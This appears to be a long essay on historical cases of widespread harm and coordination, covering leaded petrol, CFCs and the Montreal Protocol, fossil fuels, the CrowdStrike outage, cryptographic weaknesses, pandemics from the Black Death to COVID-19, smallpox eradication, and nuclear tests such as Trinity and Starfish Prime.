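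The phase-out of leaded petrol began in the 1970s, led by Japan and the United States. American regulators acted partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Much of the lead from exhaust settles near the road, so a country that removes lead from its petrol benefits even if its neighbours keep using it. Americans' average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as refiners used less lead, which gave other governments clear evidence that the phase-out worked. But Algeria did not stop selling leaded petrol for cars until 2021, 98 years after it first went on sale in the United States. Divided authority let some countries abandon leaded petrol before others, but it had not stopped nearly all of them from adopting it in the first place.

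### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants in 1928. Unlike the gases they replaced, CFCs didn't poison people or catch fire, and companies later used them in spray cans, foam and air conditioners. Because CFCs are so stable, they survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields living things from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring.

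Nobody planned a worldwide experiment on the ozone layer, and no single user of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had a noticeable effect on it. Luck also limited the damage. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have developed similar compounds with bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought this would have caused catastrophic ozone loss in every region and season by the 1970s, before scientists understood what was happening.

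An example with ten regions can illustrate why separate decisions did not solve the CFC problem. Suppose each region that uses CFCs gains 3 units of benefit, but its use does 1 unit of harm to every region, including itself.

| What one region gets | If the other nine abstain | If the other nine use CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| It abstains | 0 | −9 |
| It uses CFCs | 2 | −7 |
| It uses CFCs and loses 3 in trade | −1 | −10 |

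Without a penalty, each region does better by using CFCs whatever the others do, so all ten end up at −7 when they could all have had 0. Better information does not change this, because nobody is mistaken about the costs. The last row shows how a trade penalty can make abstaining the better choice.

The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in 1987, penalized countries that stayed out by restricting members' trade in CFCs with them. Exclusion does a country little harm if few others have joined, so the treaty was to take effect only once it had at least eleven members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply, and from the early 1990s a fund financed by richer members paid their extra costs.

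The Montreal Protocol originally required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Members meet regularly to review the science, and they can tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop nearly all production by 1996, and poorer countries followed by 2010. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and members have ended about 99% of their use of ozone-destroying chemicals. But CFCs can stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover only around 2066.

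Many firms switched from CFCs to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members agreed to cut those as well. In 2018 scientists found that someone was producing a banned CFC again. Measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. In both cases members could detect and correct the error even though they were all following one policy.

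Governments coordinated to stop the use of CFCs, which uncoordinated actors had introduced. This counts against a simple version of the brake hypothesis, in which coordination is mainly a source of danger. However, CFCs were an unusually easy case because a few companies made most of them and substitutes soon became available.

### Fossil fuels

Fossil fuels are the largest case of accumulated harm. Households, firms and governments have burned coal, oil and gas for more than two centuries, and still get about four-fifths of the world's energy from them. Carbon dioxide in the air has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to about 425, and the world has warmed by about 1.4°C. Smoke and fumes from burning these fuels also kill millions of people a year.

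The physicist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet, but the warming did not stand out from natural variation until the late twentieth century. By then nearly every country had built its economy on fossil fuels. No government had forced the others to do so, and each country had gained a great deal, including longer lives and freedom from much hard labour. A ban in 1800 would also have been a disaster, because it would have prevented those gains. The mistake has been to burn so much, and to continue for so long after people understood the danger.

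The incentives resemble those in the table, except that fossil fuels are worth far more to their users than CFCs were. A trade penalty large enough to outweigh that value would be costly for the countries imposing it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 therefore lets each country set its own target and has no penalty for missing it. Fossil fuel emissions have kept rising since, to about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

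Countries acting separately developed some of the alternatives to fossil fuels. Denmark developed wind power after the oil crises of the 1970s, Germany paid generously for solar power from 2000, and Chinese factories then made solar panels on a huge scale. The price of panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s. None of these countries needed the others' permission, whereas a world authority might have rejected solar power in 2000 as too expensive.

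Much of the warming will last for centuries, and nobody can bring back extinct species. But humanity can still change course and limit the total warming, and in most projections it remains able to recover, so climate change is not yet an irreversible civilizational mistake. It does show that damage can reach everyone even when no actor has the power to commit everyone to a course. So far, the slowness of the harm and the rise of alternatives have limited the damage more than the dispersal of decisions has.

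### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

A faulty software update can disrupt organizations around the world within minutes, whereas the harm from fossil fuels took generations to appear. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent new threat-detection data to Windows computers running its software. The program was written to read 21 inputs but received only 20, and it crashed when it tried to read the missing one. Because it ran in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed too. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

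Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 disabled 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of all Windows computers. But many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services, which had each chosen the same well-regarded supplier. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. About 97% were working again within a week.

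Some customers had tried to protect themselves by running an older version of the program, but their computers crashed too. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions but not this kind of data, which it sent to everyone at once so that they could block new attacks quickly. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to a small share of computers, it would have seen the fault within minutes and could have stopped the release. It introduced staged releases afterwards.

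Computers with other operating systems or other security software kept working, which limited the failure and made recovery easier. The harm was also immediately obvious and almost entirely reversible. A hidden flaw that took effect months after installation would have been much harder to contain. Organizations that all rely on one company's AI model face a similar risk.

### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

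Cryptography has hidden flaws of this kind. Two computers can exchange secrets only if they use the same method, so most of the internet has settled on a few standards. The older public-key methods, which let strangers communicate securely, depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. If someone finds a fast solution to one of these problems, every system that depends on it becomes vulnerable, no matter who built it.

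*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December 2026) announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so years of safe use had given false reassurance. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and have not named the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery as new and valid and said it concerns algorithms now in use.

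A replacement already exists because cryptographers expected a large quantum computer to break the older methods one day. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore ran a long public competition for "post-quantum" alternatives and published the first standards in 2024. These rest on different mathematics and also lack the newly discovered weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date to the first half of 2027.

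If everyone switches to one new method, that will create another monoculture. NIST's main choices depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST has also approved a signature method based on different mathematics, and in 2025 it chose a backup for exchanging keys that does not use lattices. There is already a reason to have backups. In late November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the new standards. The joint statement describes this attack as unrelated to the weaknesses in the older methods.

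The other safeguard is to test candidates before anyone depends on them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes researchers using an AI model in July to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, without affecting any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could easily check the attack by running the code against a weaker version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovered the keys. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing new ones anyway. Green makes an exception for the possibility that AI defeats all the hard problems that codes rely on, in which case the alternatives would fail together.

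Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the ability to change algorithms has become a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. This reliance on switching resembles the corn breeders' confidence that they could replace a failing variety quickly, and it depends on having enough warning. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first and are withholding their methods, which gives others time to switch. But the two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third could find them too, and any discoverer could publish or exploit them without the others' agreement.

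Switching also cannot protect secrets that someone has already copied. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they could read later if they learn to decrypt them. The agency also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, so its owners would have to replace it.

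## Case histories of pandemics

Farmers chose to plant the vulnerable corn and companies chose to install the faulty software, but a disease can reach people who made no such choice. Dispersal might limit it in two ways. Distance, sea or closed borders can keep populations apart, and separate governments can respond differently, so that one acts when another does not. A population can have one of these protections without the other. Independent cities may trade daily, and a remote island may be governed from a distant capital.

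### The Black Death and quarantine

The Black Death, an epidemic of plague, arrived in Sicily on ships from the eastern Mediterranean in 1347. *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A* recounts that it soon devastated Florence, Venice and Genoa, which were rival states. It then spread by sea to France and Spain and over the Alps into central Europe. Within about six years it had killed between a third and a half of Europe's people. Political frontiers made little difference, because merchants, rats and fleas kept crossing them. Egypt and Syria, which were ruled by a single sultan, suffered on a similar scale.

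Every ruler was free to close the gates, but the Black Death spread faster than anyone could learn from a neighbour's experience. Florence restricted travellers and goods as early as 1348, according to *Osler and the Infected Letter*, and still lost perhaps half its people.

Political division was more useful afterwards, because plague kept returning for some 350 years and cities could try different defences and compare them. The plague of 1348 may have killed two-thirds of the people in Ragusa (now Dubrovnik, Croatia), a small trading republic, according to Lukežić and Polašek's *Fairer and healthier world for everyone* (2021). In July 1377 Ragusa's Great Council ordered anyone arriving from a plague area to spend 30 days in isolation before entering. Residents who visited the isolation area had to stay there for 30 days too. The city depended on trade with the East, and *The Old Port of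 Dubrovnik* (2002) explains that the decree was meant to keep out plague without closing the port.

The rule made sense even though nobody knew about bacteria, because most infected travellers would fall ill well within a month. Other ports copied and changed it. Marseille detained arrivals for 40 days from 1383, and Venice opened a permanent plague hospital on an island in 1423. *Preventive Measures against Pandemics from the Beginning of Civilization to Nowadays* records that Genoa adopted the Venetian system in 1467, 90 years after Ragusa's decree. Cities also tried cruel and useless measures, such as shutting out Jews.

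### The two Samoas in 1918

The 1918 influenza pandemic offers a closer comparison, because two colonial governments about 50 km apart faced the same virus and made opposite decisions. New Zealand, which had taken Western Samoa from Germany in 1914, governed about 38,000 people there. The US Navy governed about 8,000 in American Samoa. Samoans in the two territories shared a culture and often intermarried. McLane (2013), in *Paradise Locked*, finds nothing in their diet, climate or genes to explain what followed.

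The steamer *Talune* left Auckland when influenza was widespread there, and reached Western Samoa on 7 November 1918. *Samoan Epidemic*, a 1919 newspaper article, summarizes a royal commission's findings on its arrival. The ship carried a clean bill of health. Fiji had quarantined the ship's passengers on the way, but the captain did not tell the Samoan port's health officer, who had no experience or instructions. New Zealand had made influenza a notifiable disease the day before the ship arrived, but nobody radioed the news to Samoa. Within a week there was an epidemic on the main island, and by the end of the year 7,542 people had died. NZHistory's *Influenza in Samoa* gives a later estimate of 8,500, or 22% of the population.

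John Poyer, the naval commandant in American Samoa, had no orders from Washington about influenza. But he had read about it in newspapers and radio bulletins, and at the end of October he imposed a quarantine on all arrivals. On 3 November a mail ship arrived from San Francisco after fourteen people had fallen ill on board. Poyer isolated the two who were still sick and held passengers bound for Western Samoa for five days. On 23 November he stopped all travel from Western Samoa. The navy could not watch every beach, so Samoan chiefs organized patrols that stopped boats from landing and sent them to the quarantine port. The quarantine was still in force in mid-1920, and American Samoa recorded no deaths from the pandemic.

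American Samoa also had help to spare, but a neighbour that escapes a disaster can do little for a government that refuses its help. According to McLane, three doctors and almost thirty trained assistants volunteered to go to Western Samoa, but Western Samoa's administrator, Robert Logan, never accepted. The commission thought Logan might have misread an ambiguous telegram, but said he should have asked for help anyway. Instead he cut the radio link, apparently because he was angry that Poyer would not accept mail from Western Samoa without quarantine.

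American Samoa was easier to isolate than Western Samoa, so comparing the two is not a controlled experiment. American Samoa had one legal port, about one regular ship a month in each direction, and few traders to complain about lost business, while Western Samoa depended on supply ships from infected Auckland. But isolation alone had not protected American Samoa in 1911, when measles got past a quarantine and killed 24 of every 1,000 people on its main island.

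McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, compared a wider group of Pacific territories. They called a quarantine strict if officials watched everyone on board for at least a day before letting them land, and partial if officials released passengers who seemed well.

| Territory | Border policy | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
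|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict | 0.8 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, imposed by Australia | under 10 |
| New Zealand | None | 7.4 |
| Guam | None | 45 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Nauru | None | 160 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

New Zealand's fairly low rate shows that quarantine cannot explain all the differences. McLeod and colleagues suggest that earlier immunity, poverty and crowding also mattered, and that the virus may have become milder by the time it reached places that had delayed it. They found usable records for only 11 of 25 territories. *Back to the Future* reports that, outside the Pacific, most countries that tried to quarantine ships in 1918 failed because they started too late or admitted people who were infected but not yet ill. Alaska was remote and had warning, but influenza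 still reached Cape Nome after a health officer released a ship's passengers who had no symptoms.

Because the Samoas had separate governments, Logan's failure did not determine what happened in American Samoa. But power within each territory was highly concentrated. McLane credits the American success mainly to the chiefs' cooperation and to Poyer's freedom to act without waiting for permission. A less alert commandant with the same freedom could have let the virus in, as Logan did.

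### The influenza virus of 1977

In May 1977, laboratories in north-eastern China isolated an H1N1 influenza virus, a type that had stopped circulating among people in 1957. The virus spread through the Soviet Union and then around the world, mostly infecting people too young to have been exposed to H1N1 before. Its genes were nearly identical to those of viruses from about 1950. Influenza mutates constantly, so the virus should have changed far more if it had been infecting people or animals for those 27 years, and it had probably been frozen for most of that time.

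In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, Rozo and Gronvall favoured two possible explanations for the 1977 virus's escape, either a failed trial of a live vaccine or a test in which researchers deliberately infected people to see whether a vaccine worked. An H1N1 outbreak at an American army base in 1976 had revived interest in such vaccines. Many of the 1977 samples grew poorly at high temperatures, a trait typical of viruses weakened for use in vaccines. C. M. Chu, a leading Chinese virologist, privately told a colleague that the virus came from vaccine trials involving several thousand military recruits. Rozo and Gronvall considered a single laboratory accident less likely because almost identical viruses appeared in three parts of China at nearly the same time.

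New genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. In March 2026, Joel Wertheim and colleagues published a comparison of seven viral outbreaks, which Zimmer (2026) describes. Six of the viruses had evolved normally in animals before they infected people, but the 1977 virus had a pattern of mutations like that of viruses grown in laboratories. James Lloyd-Smith, a disease ecologist who commented on the study, cautioned that scientists have samples of only a fraction of any virus's evolution.

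The details remain uncertain. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) states flatly that laboratory work released the virus, but nobody has produced records of the trial or accident. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* estimates that the virus escaped about a year before anyone detected it, which makes it hard to identify where it escaped. The World Health Organization (WHO) dismissed a laboratory accident at the time, but it relied on assurances from Soviet and Chinese laboratories.

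If this account is right, one team's mistake reached nearly every country, and no other government had a chance to refuse. In April 1976, experts at a WHO meeting had heard that several research groups planned to make live vaccines based on the virus from the American army base. The experts urged extreme caution but could not forbid the work. As in the unilateralist's curse, a single group that thought the risk acceptable would have been enough to expose everyone else to it.

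The world was lucky that the virus was mild. It killed about 5 people per 100,000, slightly fewer than seasonal influenza, although it made 76% of the cadets at the US Air Force Academy ill within nine days. Many older people were immune because they had caught similar viruses in the 1950s. Nobody would have such immunity to an organism entirely new to human bodies, such as mirror life (hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules).

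Most known leaks have stayed small. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported incidents between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 caused infections in the wider community. Unreported leaks would change the count, but judging by these figures, a leak's reach seems to depend heavily on which germ escapes. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts how, in 2005, test kits sent to laboratories in 18 countries contained H2N2, a dangerous influenza virus that had not circulated since 1968. The virus could have escaped from any of these laboratories. A single error had sent it to all 18 countries, and a coordinated warning went out to every recipient to destroy it.

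Whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory is disputed. Wertheim and colleagues found no genetic pattern of laboratory growth in the virus. This is evidence that scientists had not grown it in a laboratory for long, but it does not rule out the escape of an unaltered bat virus. A group of WHO experts favoured an animal origin in 2026.

### National policies during COVID-19

COVID-19 spread to almost every country within months, but governments responded differently. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 193 jurisdictions by excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier trends would predict. In 2020 and 2021 the average, adjusted for age, was 162 per 100,000 people. Five jurisdictions (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) openly tried to eliminate the virus. They averaged about 2 fewer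 deaths per 100,000 than expected, while the others averaged 167 more.

Physical separation helped, with islands averaging 65 excess deaths per 100,000 compared with 194 in other jurisdictions. Among islands that closed their borders completely, longer closures were associated with fewer deaths, but elsewhere the relationship was weak. But in the 19 islands with data on corruption, the link between closure length and deaths was no longer statistically significant once Boyd and colleagues controlled for corruption.

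The 33 jurisdictions that never fully closed their borders averaged 79 excess deaths per 100,000, fewer than those that did. Wealth further complicates this comparison, because 14 of the 33 were in western Europe, a wealthy region where excess mortality was generally low.

Boyd and colleagues' figures also stop before the Omicron variant reached many places that had kept COVID-19 out. *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths* (Xin, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes how Hong Kong's elimination strategy kept deaths low in 2020 and 2021 but was followed by a large epidemic in 2022. Mainland China ended its controls abruptly in December 2022. *Excess mortality in Mainland China*, a systematic review, found national estimates of 0.71 to 1.87 million excess deaths in the wave that followed. That is roughly 50 to 130 per 100,000 people, so some of the deaths China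 appeared to have prevented by 2021 had only been delayed. New Zealand used the delay better, vaccinating most people before the virus spread widely, and its cumulative excess mortality stayed below zero until April 2023.

Sweden is the best-known exception, because it relied more on recommendations than its neighbours did. *Epidemiological outcomes and policy implementation in the Nordic countries* finds that Sweden had more deaths early on but similar or lower excess mortality in the long run. Other estimates disagree, and results can vary more by method than by country. Published estimates for Germany in 2020 and 2021 range from about 88,000 to 203,000 excess deaths, according to *Mortality in Frankfurt am Main, Germany, 2020–2023*.

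Governments could act independently, but many made similar choices at nearly the same time. About 83% of the jurisdictions in Boyd and colleagues' data eventually banned arrivals from all regions or closed their borders completely. Taiwan first did so on 19 March 2020, New Zealand on 20 March and Mongolia on 24 March. The similar timing does not prove that they copied one another, because all three faced the same threat. But in a 2020 study of mostly rich countries, Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues found that governments' restrictions depended strongly on what other countries had already done. They warned that some countries might have locked down too early or too late for their own circumstances.

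Countries that quickly copied each other's policies may have saved many lives, since waiting for proof could have let the virus spread out of control. But copying also left fewer differences in policy to compare. When most of Europe closed its schools in March 2020, Sweden's decision to keep schools open for younger children became one of the few sources of evidence about what closures achieved. Although countries made their own decisions, the consequences crossed borders, because new variants that arose in one country soon spread to the rest.

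### Several vaccines at once

The benefit of variety is clearer in vaccine development. Suppose each candidate vaccine has a 20% chance of success. A government that backs one has a 20% chance of getting a vaccine, while one that backs six independent candidates has a 74% chance of getting at least one. If there is instead a 30% chance that all six succeed or fail together, the 74% falls to 58%.

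In 2020 the US government backed six leading Covid-19 vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies. Both vaccines based on messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a viral protein, received emergency authorization that December. One of the two protein-based candidates produced too weak a response in older people and needed further development. The other did not receive US authorization until July 2022. A government that had backed only protein-based vaccines might have waited about a year and a half longer. One central buyer chose this variety, though other governments also backed their own vaccines.

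Having several vaccines was also useful after approval. In the spring of 2021, European doctors linked AstraZeneca's vaccine to rare blood clots. Denmark stopped using it and relied on messenger RNA vaccines, while many poorer countries had nothing to switch to. But most of the leading Western vaccines trained the immune system on the same part of the virus, the spike protein. When Omicron appeared with a heavily altered spike, they all became less effective at preventing infection.

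China relied on inactivated-virus vaccines developed at home. By September 2021 it had fully vaccinated a billion people, but these vaccines were less effective against Omicron. Low coverage among the oldest people may have contributed more to the deaths of 2022–23 than the narrow choice of vaccines, because data from Hong Kong suggested that three doses of an inactivated vaccine protected well against death.

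I have no need to look only at COVID-19 for evidence that separate makers help reveal faults.

In April 1955 about 400,000 Americans received polio vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories, and some doses contained live virus. The vaccine left 164 people severely paralysed and killed 10. Dhawan and colleagues describe how investigators traced the cases to Cutter partly by comparing people who had received its vaccine with people who had received other manufacturers' vaccines, and Cutter's was off the market within two weeks. But the manufacturers were not fully independent, because they all used Jonas Salk's method of inactivating the virus. Swedish researchers had warned that the method was unreliable, and a second company's vaccine caused 37 cases that the public did not hear about.

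### The eradication of smallpox

Smallpox infected an estimated 50 million people a year in the 1950s, and its severe form killed around a fifth of the unvaccinated people who caught it. No country could end the threat alone, because travellers could bring the virus back from any place where it survived. In 1959 the member states of the WHO resolved to eradicate it worldwide. Progress was slow until they agreed on a larger programme in 1966, with a budget of $2.4 million. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

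The campaign to eradicate smallpox was coordinated worldwide, but it used a method that had already been tested. Doctors had used smallpox vaccine since 1796, and many countries had already eliminated the disease within their borders. The vaccine's side effects, including rare deaths, were known, and a failed campaign would have left a country roughly where it started.

The programme's first common rule, to vaccinate at least 80% of each country's population, proved inadequate. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* gives the example of Central Java, where a 1969 survey found that more than 95% of people had been vaccinated. The region still had over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people the vaccinators had missed. Elsewhere, teams raised their totals by vaccinating the same schoolchildren repeatedly.

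A better method of fighting smallpox came from local experience. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for everyone, so his team searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them. The outbreaks stopped before most people had received the vaccine. The English city of Leicester had used a similar approach in the nineteenth century, after its residents rebelled against compulsory vaccination. The worldwide plan of 1966 already included weekly case reports and vaccination of contacts, so the programme could shift its emphasis to this method without starting again.

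Field trials also improved the tools. *Smallpox Eradication* describes a freeze-dried vaccine that survived heat, and a forked needle that used less vaccine and almost anyone could learn to use in minutes. Laboratories checked the vaccine's strength, and international commissions searched for hidden cases before certifying a region free of smallpox. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* concludes that eradication would have failed without such research.

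The WHO's campaign against malaria, which began in 1955, relied heavily on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. Its leaders put little into research because they thought they already had the right tool. The campaign freed many countries from malaria, but mosquitoes became resistant and money ran short. Sri Lanka went from 17 cases in 1963 to about half a million a year by the end of the decade. The WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969.

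Success against smallpox also left countries with a shared weakness. They stopped routine vaccination, so most people alive today have no immunity to the virus. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the virus and died. Governments then destroyed their stocks of the virus or moved them to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Some countries and the WHO still keep vaccine in case smallpox returns.

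## Risks that one government or project took for everyone

If the 1977 influenza came from a vaccine trial, one team's decision spread a virus to nearly every country, but the virus was too mild to end civilization. The first half of the brake hypothesis is that no actor has had enough reach to commit everyone to a civilization-ending mistake. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, were probably the first people who had to work out whether they had that much reach.

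### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, met with a small group of theorists in Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that a nuclear explosion would produce unprecedented heat. Very hot atomic nuclei can fuse, which releases more heat. If the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans began to fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet.

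The physicist Hans Bethe thought this was very unlikely (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024). Oppenheimer still took a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's reactor research and was on holiday there. They agreed that the question needed more work.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test. A reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. They calculated the gain by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion, and that each fusion released the most energy possible. Both assumptions exaggerated the danger. They calculated the loss from the energy that the nuclei would pass to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent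 to those X-rays, so the energy escapes.

The report called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 post that works through the calculation, puts the factor in the thousands at lower temperatures but at 1.6 at the most dangerous one. The air would have to be at billions of degrees for the margin to be that narrow, and a bomb reaches only millions. A sphere 57 metres in radius would also have to be that hot throughout, because otherwise the fast particles from each fusion would fly out of the hot region before giving up their energy. The first bomb fell short of this by a factor of about 100 million.

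Before the first test, however, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that the scientists could not strictly rule out ignition at the time. The 1946 report ended with a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way and a recommendation for further research. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator partly to settle the matter. The experimenters, who were not told why the measurements were wanted, found that fusion was even less likely than assumed in the report.

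Bethe dismissed the idea that the project had gambled. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball quotes his view that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities. Bethe was right that the air could not ignite, but the physicists' confidence in 1945 rested on a theory that they had extended well beyond any experiment.

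### Who decided, and by what standard

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no such figure and no basis for calculating one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up. Ball questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations match Compton's memoirs almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because he never corrected the published interview.

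If Compton did apply that standard, it was a lenient one. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people then alive is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations. Almost none of the 2.3 billion knew about the bomb, and most lived outside the United States.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously but objects to the conditions in which they checked it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord suggests that a second team could have studied the problem separately and a "red team" could have looked for the best arguments against going ahead. These steps would have given the project some of the independent judgement that dispersed authority is supposed to provide, without telling another government.

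Ord's strongest evidence that outside checks mattered is a later mistake. In 1954, scientists at Los Alamos predicted that Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, would release as much energy as 5 million tons of TNT. They had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other, and the explosion was three times as large as they expected.

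A calculation can't reduce a risk below the chance that the calculation is wrong in a way that matters. Suppose there was a 1% chance of a serious error in the ignition work and, if there was one, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the air would burn. The risk would then be one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit, however reassuring the result of the calculation. Castle Bravo is an imperfect guide to the chance of a serious error, because its designers were making their best guess at a yield, while the ignition report erred towards overstating the danger at each uncertain step.

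By the morning of the Trinity test in July 1945, the possibility that the bomb would destroy the world had become a joke. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes Enrico Fermi taking bets on it. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, was annoyed at first but later decided that the talk had calmed people's nerves.

Having more than one bomb programme made the problem worse. As Ord notes, if Teller's fear had been correct, a secret German test could have killed everyone as easily as an American one. This situation fits the unilateralist's curse. Fear of a German bomb was also the Americans' main reason for continuing. When Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear chain reaction might continue without limit, Heisenberg gave no definite answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was unhappy about the possibility and sometimes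 joked about scientists setting the globe on fire. According to Ball, however, Germany gave the bomb low priority because its physicists doubted they could finish one in time for the war.

### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb about 400 km above Johnston Island in the Pacific. The test, called Starfish Prime, added so many electrons to Earth's magnetic field that it created an artificial radiation belt, four years after the natural belts were discovered. *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test* (Stassinopoulos, 2015) reports that seven satellites failed within months, mostly because radiation ruined their solar cells. The communications satellite Telstar, launched a day after the test, received about 100 times the radiation dose its builders had expected.

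Outsiders had objected in advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Criticism of High Altitude Bomb Tests Answered* (1962) names the British astronomers Lovell, Hoyle and Ryle among the critics, who worried about the radiation belts and the apparent lack of international consultation. President Kennedy responded by asking a group of American scientists to review the plans. Van Allen and other prominent Americans predicted, according to Time, that any extra radiation near Earth would disappear in a few days, but some of it lasted for years.

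Some critics wrongly expected the explosion to destroy the natural belts. But The Harvard Crimson's *Brief Danger*, an opinion piece from that September, rejects the government's defence that nobody could have foreseen the effects. Lovell had warned that the test would interfere with radio astronomy and might endanger people in space. In an oral history held by the American Institute of Physics, a scientist who helped assess the damage recalls a scramble to find out whether American astronauts could still fly through the belts to the Moon, and whether the radiation would kill Soviet cosmonauts already in orbit.

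The American reviewers were less independent than their number might suggest. Smithsonian Magazine's *Going Nuclear Over the Pacific* describes how Van Allen agreed to help the military with nuclear explosions in space in May 1958, on the day he announced his discovery. The article also quotes the historian James Fleming, who guessed that the motive was a belief that the Russians would do it if the Americans didn't. The Soviet Union ran its own high-altitude tests in October 1962.

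Dispersed authority produced better-informed criticism in this case, because astronomers in Britain could speak without risking an American career, but they could not stop the test. Protection came a year later through coordination, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

### Apollo 11's quarantine

*Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) traces concern about contamination from the Moon to 1962, when the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a remote possibility that explorers would bring back organisms able to destroy life on Earth. For the 1969 landing, NASA, the American space agency, built a laboratory in Houston and planned to isolate the astronauts, their samples and anyone who came into contact with them for 21 days.

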